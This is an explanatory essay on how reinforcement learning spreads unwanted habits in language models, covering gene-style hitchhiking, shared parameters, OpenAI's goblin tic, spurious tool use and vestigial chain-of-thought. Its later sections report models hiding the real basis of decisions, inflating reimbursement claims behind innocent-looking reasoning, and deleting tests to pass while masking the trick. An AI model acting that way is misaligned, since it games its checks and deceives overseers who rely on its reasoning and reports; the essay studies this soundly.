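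Another problem with the winner-take-all result is that it depends on what counts as one rollout. Suppose the version with the habit has eight possible wordings, each with a probability of 0.05, while the version without it has a single wording with a probability of 0.1. If each wording has its own log-weight, each of the eight gets a push of 0.025 and the single one gets 0.05. The habit's odds now fall from 4 to about 3.90. Rad and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for any reasonable way of grouping solutions into modes. That seems right for whether accuracy rises or falls, but it can't be right in general for which correct solution wins. The grouping makes no difference under the natural gradient, because every correct wording gets the same push.

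Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because the model builds each rollout from many smaller choices instead of having a separate weight for each complete rollout.

### Choices drawn independently

The opposite extreme from clones is to make each choice independently, with its own probability. Baluja's population-based incremental learning (1994), an early estimation-of-distribution algorithm, works this way. It replaces crossover, the genetic algorithm's version of recombination, with independent draws from a vector of probabilities.

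Suppose a policy of this kind is correct half the time and shows the habit 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct. The choice that determines success gets an expected push of 0.25 and the habit gets none, so the habit's odds among correct rollouts stay at 4. The habit also cannot stay tied to a strategy. If A and the remark appeared together in 18 of 100 rollouts by chance, we would expect them to appear together in 8.4 of the next 100.

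Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, give an equation that puts this on the same scale as biology. If recombination comes before selection, the next frequency of a pair of gene variants is proportional to

w × (P(AB) - rD)

where w is the fitness of the pair. With r = 1, the expression in parentheses becomes P(A)P(B), and the association disappears in a single generation. That is twice the highest recombination rate in any real organism, so drawing choices independently mixes them more thoroughly than sex does.

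But independent choices also break up combinations that need to stay together. A proof can call its unknown x or y as long as it keeps to one. If a model picked the letter independently each time, with equal chances, a proof that used the unknown ten times would be consistent only about 0.2% of the time. A language model's later choices must depend on earlier ones for it to write anything coherent.

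### Genes judged by their average partner

The best support for the comparison with recombination comes from *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014), which shows that, under weak selection, the standard equations for a sexual population are identical to those of a repeated game between genes. In this game, each gene is a player, its variants are the moves it can make, and a variant's frequency is the probability of that move. All the genes receive the same payoff, which depends on the organism's fitness. A 2012 preprint by the same authors, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, gives a derivation.

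Weak selection means that every combination of variants has a fitness between 1 - s and 1 + s, where s is very small. Recombination then quickly brings linkage disequilibrium (D) down to about the size of s. With s = 0.01, this takes roughly 14 generations. From then on, the frequency xᵢ of a variant approximately follows

next xᵢ = xᵢ × (1 + s mᵢ) / (1 + s m̄)

Here mᵢ is the variant's average payoff over all the partners it might have, and m̄ is the average over the whole population. Chastain and colleagues call mᵢ the variant's mixability. The rule is the multiplicative weights update. Barton, Novak and Paixão point out in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science* that researchers in computer science, statistics and economics have discovered it many times.

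Selection favors gene variants that do well on average when there is recombination, and the best combination of variants when there isn't. A made-up table of fitness values for two genes shows the difference.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| **a₂** | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Suppose a₁ and b₁ each have a frequency of 20% and occur independently. The average fitness of a₁ is then 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.94, compared with 0.98 for a₂. The same figures apply to b₁ and b₂, so a₁ and b₁ both become rarer, although together they make the fittest organism. Without recombination, the 4% of organisms with both variants would each leave the most offspring, and their clones would take over the population.

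If recombination places a gene variant alongside a fair sample of other genes, the variant can't seem useful just because it happened to occur with good ones. A neutral variant and its alternative then have the same average fitness, so selection favors neither. This is very close to what optimists want from training.

Meir and Parkes show that the genes can't stay perfectly independent, because selection creates associations between them. In their example, two genes start out independent. After one generation at the maximum recombination rate of one half, 9.4% of the population has a particular pair of variants, compared with the 8.8% expected under independence. They also prove that at any recombination rate, including zero, selection changes a variant's frequency according to its average success across the partners it actually has.

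Selection averages over partners with or without sex, and recombination changes which partners are included. The conference version of *Algorithms, Games, and Evolution* (2014) similarly describes recombination as the framework in which the multiplicative update operates.

The earlier rollouts illustrate this if we treat the strategy and the remark as genes. Rollouts with the remark succeed more often, 49% against 41%, only because the remark appears more often with the better strategy. Selection without recombination would therefore favor the remark. If the strategies were evenly mixed between rollouts with and without the remark, both groups would succeed 44% of the time.

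The policy gradient also makes a fair comparison, because it compares the remark with its absence after the same strategy. It does this without any mixing, so the remark and the strategy stay linked.

Other objections to this account of evolution concern its long-run predictions. *Game changing mutation* objects that Chastain and colleagues do not show that the process converges, although the Chastain preprint cites an earlier proof for weak selection. Meir and Parkes argue that convergence to any equilibrium is enough to maximize the quantity that evolution is supposed to maximize in the game. Neither objection affects the formula for a single generation.

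### Choices that depend on earlier text

In terms of the game, an asexual population is one player who chooses among whole genomes, as Meir and Parkes note, while a sexual population has one player per gene. A language model has something like one player for every text it might have written so far, and each player chooses only the next token. (In a real network these players share parameters, so they are not fully separate.)

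Each player's payoff averages over everything the model might write next, including anything its own token makes more likely, but not over different earlier texts. The remark after strategy A and the remark after strategy B therefore belong to different players, and neither gains by changing the probability of its remark.

This arrangement can keep combinations that recombination would break up. Suppose the values in the fitness table are rewards. A model chooses a₁ 20% of the time, and after either a₁ or a₂ it chooses b₁ 20% of the time. Choosing b₁ raises the reward by 0.20 after a₁ and lowers it by 0.10 after a₂. The update makes b₁ more common after a₁ and less common after a₂, a distinction that freely mixed genes could not maintain. Because the model keeps separate probabilities for separate contexts, it can preserve a useful pairing, but it can also keep a useless remark attached to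 one strategy.

The order of the choices also helps settle the disagreement about correct solutions. In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, if the model is first equally likely to go right or wrong and then adds the habit to 80% of its correct solutions, training on average doesn't push the habit either way. Its odds stay at 4, as in the neutral analysis. If the three possibilities are instead tokens competing at the same point, the odds rise to about 4.65, as in the clone picture, because choosing the habit then affects success: one of the alternatives to it leads to failure.

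This second effect is large only when failure is a likely alternative at that point. If the failing token has a probability of 2% and the other two keep their 4 to 1 ratio, the log-odds between those two change by about 0.012 per step instead of 0.15. The neutral analysis therefore fits better for phrases that a model adds to a solution already likely to succeed, while the winner-take-all analysis fits better when two good methods compete with a bad one as the model chooses its method.

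### Blending parents and merging models

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to whole models that learn from one another's output or that developers merge. In this framework, averaging is nearly the opposite of recombination. Gilestro compares training a model on the average of several parents' outputs to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would halve a rare favorable variant at every cross. After five crosses, only 1/32 of it would remain. Genes aren't diluted this way because an offspring inherits a variant whole or not at all.

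Gilestro proves a version of Jenkin's point for rare skills. Averaging over N parents makes a rare skill about N times as likely to appear in the mixture, but 1/N as frequent when it does, so adding parents does not improve its chance of survival.

Gilestro's framework treats merging as the counterpart of recombination. Merging combines the parameters of separately trained models. Combining three specialists, each trained from the same starting model on a different family of puzzles, produced merged models that scored 0.65 overall, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With a larger starting model, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. In biology, the corresponding advantage of sex is the Fisher-Muller effect, in which two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals can come together in one descendant.

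Merging models usually means averaging their parameters, however, which also dilutes each specialist's contribution. On harder puzzles the averaged model scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while a system that sent each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. Repeated merging could also do serious damage. After six generations, lineages that had to merge every time ended at 0.27, compared with 0.80 for lineages that never merged.

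Gilestro's analysis concerns whole models, and only the dilution carries over to gradients averaged within a batch. If one rollout in eight contains a useful step, averaging shrinks that rollout's gradient to an eighth of its size. But the averaged gradient is added to parameters that retain earlier updates, whereas blending inheritance averages the inherited traits themselves again in every generation. If the useful step appears in one rollout in eight in every batch, its contributions therefore add up, and the swamping Jenkin described doesn't happen.

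The Fisher-Muller effect also carries over, through sampling. Suppose a model takes each of two useful steps independently in 10% of its rollouts, so only 1% contain both. If training raises each step to 50%, a quarter of new rollouts will contain both, even if no rewarded rollout in the early batches did. This requires that what the model learns about the second step from rollouts without the first step also applies when the first step is present. A network can transfer this learning because it uses many of the same parameters in both situations, whereas a table with separate probabilities for every preceding text would not.

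The damage from merging models carries over less well to averaging gradients. Gilestro taught pairs of language models opposite conventions for ambiguous questions, such as which direction to sort a list when the question didn't specify one. Merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those questions, while either parent scored 0.23 to 0.25. A policy that has learned both conventions can pick one at random and follow it through a whole rollout. If the reward accepts either convention, averaging the gradients of those rollouts makes both more likely without forcing any single answer to compromise between them.

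Separately trained networks can also store the same skill in differently numbered internal units, so averaging their parameters mixes units that don't correspond. In one of Gilestro's tests on small image classifiers, matching the units before merging cut the resulting error from 0.04 to 0.001. Gradients from one batch don't have this problem because they are all computed on the same copy of the network.

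## Habits that share parameters with useful behavior or earn reward themselves

In many white cats, the gene variant that turns the coat white also causes deafness. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. Recombination can break up linkage between two genes, but it can't separate the white coat from the deafness, however many crosses a breeder makes, because both come from the same variant.

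Neural networks have a similar problem because most parameters help determine many choices. An update that strengthens a useful choice can also change an unrelated habit, even if the two never appear in the same rollout.

Recombination also doesn't protect against a habit that earns reward itself. It helps selection act on each gene variant according to that variant's own effect, so favored variants spread more easily.

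### Shared parameters

Suppose a useful choice has probability p and raises the average reward by Δ, while a habit elsewhere in the text has probability q and changes the average reward by δ. One small update then changes the habit's log-odds by an average of about

η × [K × p(1 - p)Δ + L × q(1 - q)δ]

K measures how much the two choices overlap in the network. We multiply each parameter's effect on the log-odds of the useful choice by its effect on the log-odds of the habit, then add up the products. L is the sum of the squares of the parameters' effects on the log-odds of the habit. If the choices share no parameters, K is 0, and an inert habit (δ = 0) gets no push. Otherwise, training on the useful choice makes even an inert habit more common if K is positive and rarer if K is negative.

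In a small example, the log-odds of the useful choice are a + c and those of the habit are b + c/2, where a, b and c are parameters. Training on the useful choice raises a and c equally, so each rise of 2 in the useful choice's log-odds raises the habit's by 0.5. If the habit doesn't affect reward, it goes from 10% of rollouts to about 21% as the useful choice goes from 20% to 90%. More rollouts per update would make this rise more predictable, but not smaller.

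Researchers could measure how this differs from hitchhiking. In the two-choice model, the remark's probability after each strategy never changed, but with shared parameters the habit's probability changes within each situation, including situations where the useful choice never comes up.

A harmful habit can also spread this way, but usually not forever. If the useful choice adds 20 percentage points and the habit in the example subtracts two, the shared parameter at first pushes the habit up about seven times as hard as the lost reward pushes it down. Once the model makes the useful choice in 99% of rollouts, it has little left to learn about that choice, and the downward push is larger. Training can then lower b, which affects only the habit. An inert habit gets no such correction and stays at its new level.

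### Rewards that favor the habit

A habit can be selected directly even if it shares no parameters with useful behavior. If the reward is slightly higher on average when the habit appears, then δ is positive, and the policy gradient correctly follows a flawed reward by making the habit more common.

Averaging makes this problem worse. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and, on average, gives 0.02 more to those containing a certain figure of speech. If half the answers contain it and the scores are as noisy as a coin toss, this preference is too small to stand out from chance in a group of eight rollouts. But over 300 updates of 2,048 rollouts each, the expected gain in the habit's log-odds is about 16 times the spread due to chance. For a figure of speech that appears in only 1% of answers, the gain is still about three times the spread.

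Averaging gradients over many rollouts protects a model from learning accidental associations, but it also lets the model learn very small flaws in the reward. A developer who reads a few dozen scored answers would probably not notice that a habit raises the reward by 0.02.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-known example is a habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

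The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy," for which the model was instructed to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The instructions explain part of this difference, because a playful writer is more likely to use fanciful metaphors. But they don't explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next. To find out, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of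 the datasets in the audit.

Training made goblins more common because responses that mentioned them got higher scores. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, so the habit was itself rewarded and did not just spread alongside other rewarded behavior.

The comparison leaves some doubt about what the reward favored. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. The word would then have been partly a hitchhiker on a playful style. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in each output and scoring it again. OpenAI does not report such a test, the number of datasets, or the size of the score difference. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how strongly the reward favored creature words.

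### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also became more common when it didn't. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without that prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion.

Shared parameters would produce this result. Suppose a word appears in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of the others. If training adds 0.7 to the word's log-odds in both situations, it roughly doubles both rates. The network has apparently learned to use the word more in general, not only with the Nerdy prompt. Hitchhiking on a choice within the Nerdy rollouts can't explain this by itself, because responses without the Nerdy prompt never received the reward.

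A matching run without the Nerdy reward would have been stronger evidence, since some other part of training could have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't describe one, and says only that the evidence as a whole suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

Transfer between situations can also be useful, and developers often rely on it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues study whether rewarding beneficial behavior in some realistic situations improves a model's behavior in others. If good behavior can transfer this way, unwanted habits such as the goblins presumably can too.

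OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected texts. The reward favors a playful style, and some rewarded outputs contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. When developers use these outputs for fine-tuning, the model learns the tic again from its own writing.

A model that imitates an unselected sample of its own outputs keeps each word at the same frequency on average, with small changes due to chance, so imitation alone would not close this loop. The word becomes more common only if the examples contain it more often than the model's current outputs do. That can happen because a reward that favors the word helped select the examples, or because the examples come from a different situation.

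A made-up case shows how large the second effect can be. A word appears in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.02% of the others. The developer collects examples for the next model, a tenth of them from Nerdy responses, and leaves out the instructions that produced them. The word appears in about 0.22% of these examples, so a model that learns to match them will use it about eleven times as often in ordinary conversation, even if nothing rewards the word at this stage.

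OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. The habit therefore persisted outside the situation in which it began. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the fine-tuning examples and how much from rewards.

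OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to stop it from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction. It suppresses the words without changing the parameters that make them likely.

The explanation comes from the company, and outsiders can't check it without the reward scores and training data. There is better evidence for the habit itself. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that people who used GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to software agents, had noticed the model calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

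### A label that came with one kind of question

The goblin habit began with a reward that favored it. A useless association can also form when the reward is accurate but the developer chose the prompts poorly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. The model could search the web, which helps with factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with math. The researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question but to no math problems. After training, they gave the model math problems with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched the web.

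They tried three cues, each in a separate training run: a made-up web index label, a tag with the word "reference," and an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The table shows the search rates on two sets of math problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K.

| Cue | DeepMath: with cue | DeepMath: without | GSM8K: with cue | GSM8K: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web index label** | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
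| **Reference tag** | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| **Answer instruction** | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the web index label on GSM8K. When the researchers trained the model without any cue, adding one to the test problems raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

The extra searches often did little harm. On GSM8K, the model with the web index label solved 83.0% of problems when the label was present and 84.4% when it was absent. A reward for correct answers would therefore hardly discourage the searches, and a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss them.

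### Why averaging could not remove the label

The policy samples its tokens at random, so training can compare rollouts with and without a search on the same question. But Yang and colleagues chose where to put the cue, and they included it in all eight rollouts on each factual question and in none on math problems. Training therefore never included a math problem with the cue, so it lacked the comparison that would have shown the cue was useless.

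The updates were right for the situations that occurred in training. Searching helped with factual questions, so the updates made it more common there. The network made the mistake when it applied what it had learned to a new combination.

In a simple model of the search decision, the log-odds of searching on a factual question with the cue are b + f + c, where b is the baseline, f is the contribution of the factual question and c is the contribution of the cue. Every rollout that changes f changes c by the same amount. If training raises the log-odds on these questions by 4 and b stays the same, f and c each rise by 2. The log-odds of searching on a math problem with the cue would then also rise by 2, which would raise a search rate of 2% to about 13%.

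Dividing the credit differently would require different prompts, such as factual questions without the cue and math problems with it, rather than more rollouts on the same questions.

Yang and colleagues tried this with the answer instruction. They varied the share of the questions with the cue that called for a search.

| Share of cued questions that called for a search | Rise in searches on DeepMath (points) | Rise on GSM8K (points) |
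|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| **90%** | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| **80%** | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| **70%** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **60%** | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| **50%** | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The drop between 80% and 70% is surprisingly sharp. The simple model predicts a gradual decline, since c would still get about 70% as much credit as f if half of all questions had the cue. But math problems with the cue now occur in training, and any search that leads to a wrong answer on a problem the model would otherwise have solved lowers c. Chance may also have sharpened the drop, because each condition had only one training run. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold would be similar for other cues or longer training.

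### When no shortcut formed

The cue had little effect in several other conditions. When the researchers attached code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the math problems, the model did not start running much unneeded Python on factual questions. The cues raised Python use by at most 1.4 points more than they did in models trained without them.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence. Over 30 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on DeepMath. A shortcut formed only for the tool the model had learned to use well. They warn that models may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable.

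A narrower explanation fits the results equally well. Training changed how the model handled factual questions, and part of that change came to depend on the cue. Training changed how it handled math problems much less, so there was less that could come to depend on the cue. If this is right, a model that already used a tool expertly before training might form hardly any shortcut, despite being more competent. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the experiment with a model that starts out good at searching.

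The meaning of the cue also mattered. The researchers swapped the cues, pairing factual questions with the code-related ones. The model still learned to search on factual questions, but the code-related cues raised its search rate on math problems by at most 3.5 points. The network probably already associated a web index label with web search more strongly than it did a Python header, which would mean more overlap from the start in the earlier formula. With the search-related cues on math problems, no meaningful Python shortcut formed.

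### Penalizing unneeded searches

To prevent the shortcut, Yang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to label each tool call during training as needed or unneeded, based on whether a competent model could have answered the question without that tool. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each unneeded call reduced the reward by 0.5. Needed calls earned no bonus, because a bonus might have encouraged the model to make more of them.

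With this penalty, the search rate on math problems with a cue fell to between 0% and 0.3%, and accuracy on those problems stayed the same or improved. The penalty directly lowers the reward for an unneeded search, so the same kind of selection that made goblins common now reduces the habit.

The penalty does not supply the missing comparison, because the model still never saw a math problem with the cue during training. It must have worked indirectly, perhaps by making the model more reluctant to search in general. That could be a problem on factual questions, where the model needs to search. The published results for the penalty cover only math problems, so they don't show whether this happens. The judge also adds a reward that may have its own flaws, and averaging would teach the model those too.

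### Irrelevant numbers

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant details. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, added one or two useless facts to each problem in MATH-500, such as the values of variables that the problem never used. Before training, these facts caused a 39% relative drop in the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After 2,000 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct answers, the relative drop was only about 17%.

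This does not contradict the experiment with search cues. Using an irrelevant number in a calculation usually produces a wrong answer, so the reward discourages it. Ordinary math training does not link irrelevant numbers to success the way Yang and colleagues linked their cues to searching. Outcome rewards seem to remove a bad dependence only when it leads to fewer correct answers in training.

Fu and colleagues also compared GRPO with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Starting from the same model and using the same data, distillation produced higher accuracy than GRPO on the original problems but lower accuracy when the problems included the useless facts. Imitation does not directly train the model to distinguish the parts of a solution that mattered from the incidental parts.

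The broader claim is that a model relies more consistently on its own written reasoning as it becomes less sensitive to irrelevant facts. The evidence for this is weaker. Across saved versions of two models, the two changes had a correlation of -0.68 (p = 0.065). That p-value fits a sample of eight points, which would have to include the two starting versions, whose changes are zero by definition.

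### Routines that create their own evidence

In the tool experiment, the developer's prompts created the misleading association. An agent can also create one through its own behavior. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

The researchers illustrate this with a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals the agent should go to. The agent can't see the signal again, so it must remember it. As training continues, the agent settles into taking one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. It can then identify the right goal from its location and forget the signal without losing any reward. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, the agent slipped from one path to the other and often went to the wrong goal.

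Policy confounding occurs when what an agent usually experiences in a situation differs from what would happen if someone placed it in that situation directly. Location predicts the goal only while the agent follows its routine.

*Breaking Habits* gives another example, a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent can see its location and whether it has the key. It starts near the key and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door with it, minus a small penalty for each step. An agent next to the door almost always has the key, so it can learn to move toward the door without checking.

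The table shows what happens beside the door as the agent becomes more reliable. The advantages use a baseline that depends only on location, as they would for an agent that ignores the key.

| Chance of making the best move | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 83.2% | 0.305 | -0.695 |
| **70%** | 98.2% | 0.040 | -0.960 |
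| **90%** | 99.9% | 0.006 | -0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits. As the agent improves, it less often sees a case where the key matters.

### How far the advantage corrects the routine

*Breaking Habits* proves a formula that explains the pattern in the last two columns:

advantage = (1 - P) × (Q - average Q of the alternatives)

P is the probability of this combination of situation and action, given only what the agent pays attention to. Q is the average reward that follows it. In the first row, the agent has the key and moves toward the door on 41.6% of its visits. That earns a reward of 1, while everything else that happens there earns about 0.48 on average, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.48), or about 0.30. The advantage shrinks as P approaches 1.

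Without the baseline, each successful move toward the door would get a weight of 1, however routine it was. Since the network uses many of the same parameters with and without the key, reinforcing these moves would also make the agent more likely to go to the door without it. With the advantage, the routine move has almost no weight, while the rare failure has a weight of nearly -1. This is why agents trained on advantages kept checking the key in the earlier comparison of the two kinds of training.

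The baseline doesn't change the exact policy gradient, so it helps only because real training estimates that gradient from samples. It also can't give weight to a failure that is missing from the batch. When the agent makes the best move 80% of the time, it lacks the key on only about 0.3% of its visits next to the door. A batch with 64 of these visits would include none without the key about 83% of the time.

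Normalizing the advantages undoes much of the benefit. If every advantage in a batch is close to zero, dividing by their standard deviation makes them large again, and the routine move regains its weight in the update. Most implementations of PPO normalize advantages, and *Breaking Habits* suggests that this is why the agents in the icy maze failed even though PPO uses advantages.

Larger batches helped agents trained without the baseline in two of the three test environments, but had little effect in the maze with the signal. When an agent in that maze always takes the same two paths, more rollouts mostly repeat the same misleading association.

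More varied experience was often a better remedy. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, including that of earlier versions of the agent. Agents continued to do well on the ice when the store held the last 100,000 experiences, but their performance there declined when it held only the last 10,000, nearly all of them from the settled routine. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze with the signal.

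The same randomness was not enough in the corridor with the key. The table suggests this is because an agent that starts near the key and makes mostly good moves rarely reaches the door without it. To learn that the key matters there, the agent would need to start some attempts next to the door without the key.

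## Reasoning text that no longer affects the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often includes text that seems to do nothing, from restated questions to gibberish. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) compares this text to vestigial organs. Biddulph came to think that reinforcement learning keeps whatever text accompanied high reward, even if the model no longer needs it to reach the answer. Biddulph had originally expected training to trim the chain of thought until every token was useful.

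### Reinforced or merely left over

Reasoning text that doesn't affect the answer could be there because training makes useless text more common, or because the text was once useful and stayed after it stopped mattering. These two explanations need different evidence.

On average, training neither raises nor lowers the probability of a phrase that doesn't affect success, so useless text becomes more common only through something else, such as chance, a link to an earlier useful choice, shared parameters or a flaw in the reward. Text that was once useful can stay common without any of these, because nothing makes it less likely once it stops affecting success.

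Biddulph describes a race between reasoning that states a rule and a direct answer that follows the rule without stating it. To illustrate how such a race could go, suppose a model states the right rule with probability q and then always answers correctly. Otherwise it answers directly, with a success rate s that starts at 50%. The expected gradient is q(1 - q)(1 - s) for the log-odds of stating the rule and (1 - q)s(1 - s) for the log-odds of a correct direct answer. The table shows how often the model states the rule by the time its direct answers are 99% correct.

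| States the rule at the start | States the rule at the end |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

In the first row, direct answers become reliable long before stating the rule can become common. In the last row, the model ends up stating the rule nearly every time, although it would be right 99% of the time without it. In both cases, how often the model states the rule then barely changes, because almost no reward is left to gain. So how often a trained model states its rule can depend mostly on how often it did so before training.

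### The loan experiment

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it restated the application.

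This resembles the first row of the table. A chat model hardly ever writes that it is rejecting people for being American, and Arditi and colleagues point out that training can't easily reinforce a statement that never appears.

At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without any reasoning. The model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt, which asks for reasoning, and 81.3% with a prompt that asks only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, since the model usually doesn't need it, and attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format.

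That seems too generous. The researchers drew the two nationalities with equal probability, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A model that knew the answer in 47% of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 73.6%, and one that knew it in 63% of cases would score about 81.3%. The unfamiliar format may explain some of the shortfall, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that the text had no effect on the answer.

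Arditi and colleagues had already found evidence that the reasoning does affect the answer. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning unchanged and asked the model for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all should have flipped if the model had ignored its reasoning.

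The reasoning text evidently influenced the decision without stating the reason for it. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model's output described this as a minor concern when he was Canadian and as a sign of financial strain when he was American. If the output describes an American's deficit as trivial, the model will probably approve the loan and lose the reward, so training should favor wording that fits the applicant's nationality.

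One commenter suspected that the model decides first, writes an excuse, and then copies its answer from the excuse because that is easier than looking back at the application. If so, the dependence on the text is fragile and should fade with longer or more varied training. In a follow-up, Arditi let the model add to the frozen reasoning before it answered, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When Arditi deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new ending, only about 37% stayed the same. The trained model probably has two ways of reaching the answer and relies mainly on the text when the text is there.

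A comment on Biddulph's post describes a cleaner case, though it gives no figures. A model filed reimbursement claims and earned more reward for larger ones, but lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent reasoning, and kept inflating them when the commenter scrambled or deleted that reasoning.

### Text that helped at the time

Some of the text that Biddulph calls useless was helping the model answer correctly at the time training reinforced it. Arditi and colleagues also tried other rules, including one that approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. Under this rule, an untrained model that dwells on income will usually approve the wrong people. It is right more often when its reasoning skips income or focuses on something irrelevant, such as a master's degree. Before training, the researchers measured how using each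 attribute in the reasoning correlated with answering correctly. Training tended to make uses with a positive correlation more common and those with a negative correlation less common.

Biddulph interprets this as training reinforcing text that only correlated with reward. But the model samples its reasoning before its answer, so on the same application, text that leads to more correct answers causes reward, even if it looks foolish. The text becomes vestigial only if the model later learns to answer correctly regardless of what reasoning it writes.

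The same objection applies to Biddulph's reading of an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When training penalized reasoning that mentioned this trick, the model wrote long attempts at a genuine solution and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that the attempts had once helped to solve the problem but no longer served a purpose. They may still have been useful, because if the model quietly deleted the tests only after a long failed attempt, starting an attempt raised its chance of a reward.

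### Reasoning that was idle throughout

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the text matters before and after training. They cut a chain of thought after its first k tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had originally given. They then compared this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

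causal importance = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If the original answer is as likely after three words as after the full text, the causal importance is close to 0.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained separately on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithms. The causal importance of the reasoning text fell during training on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. In these models, the answer was largely determined before they wrote any reasoning.

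Yu and colleagues also trained a second set of models that had to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up with little causal importance and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, the direct models did about as well as the models that reasoned, scoring roughly five percentage points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points ahead.

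On the first group of tasks, the model probably wrote reasoning because it was prompted to, not because the reasoning had once been useful, since a model that never wrote any learned just as much. The tasks on which causal importance fell are better candidates for Biddulph's race, but it could have fallen either because the text got worse or because the model relied on it less.

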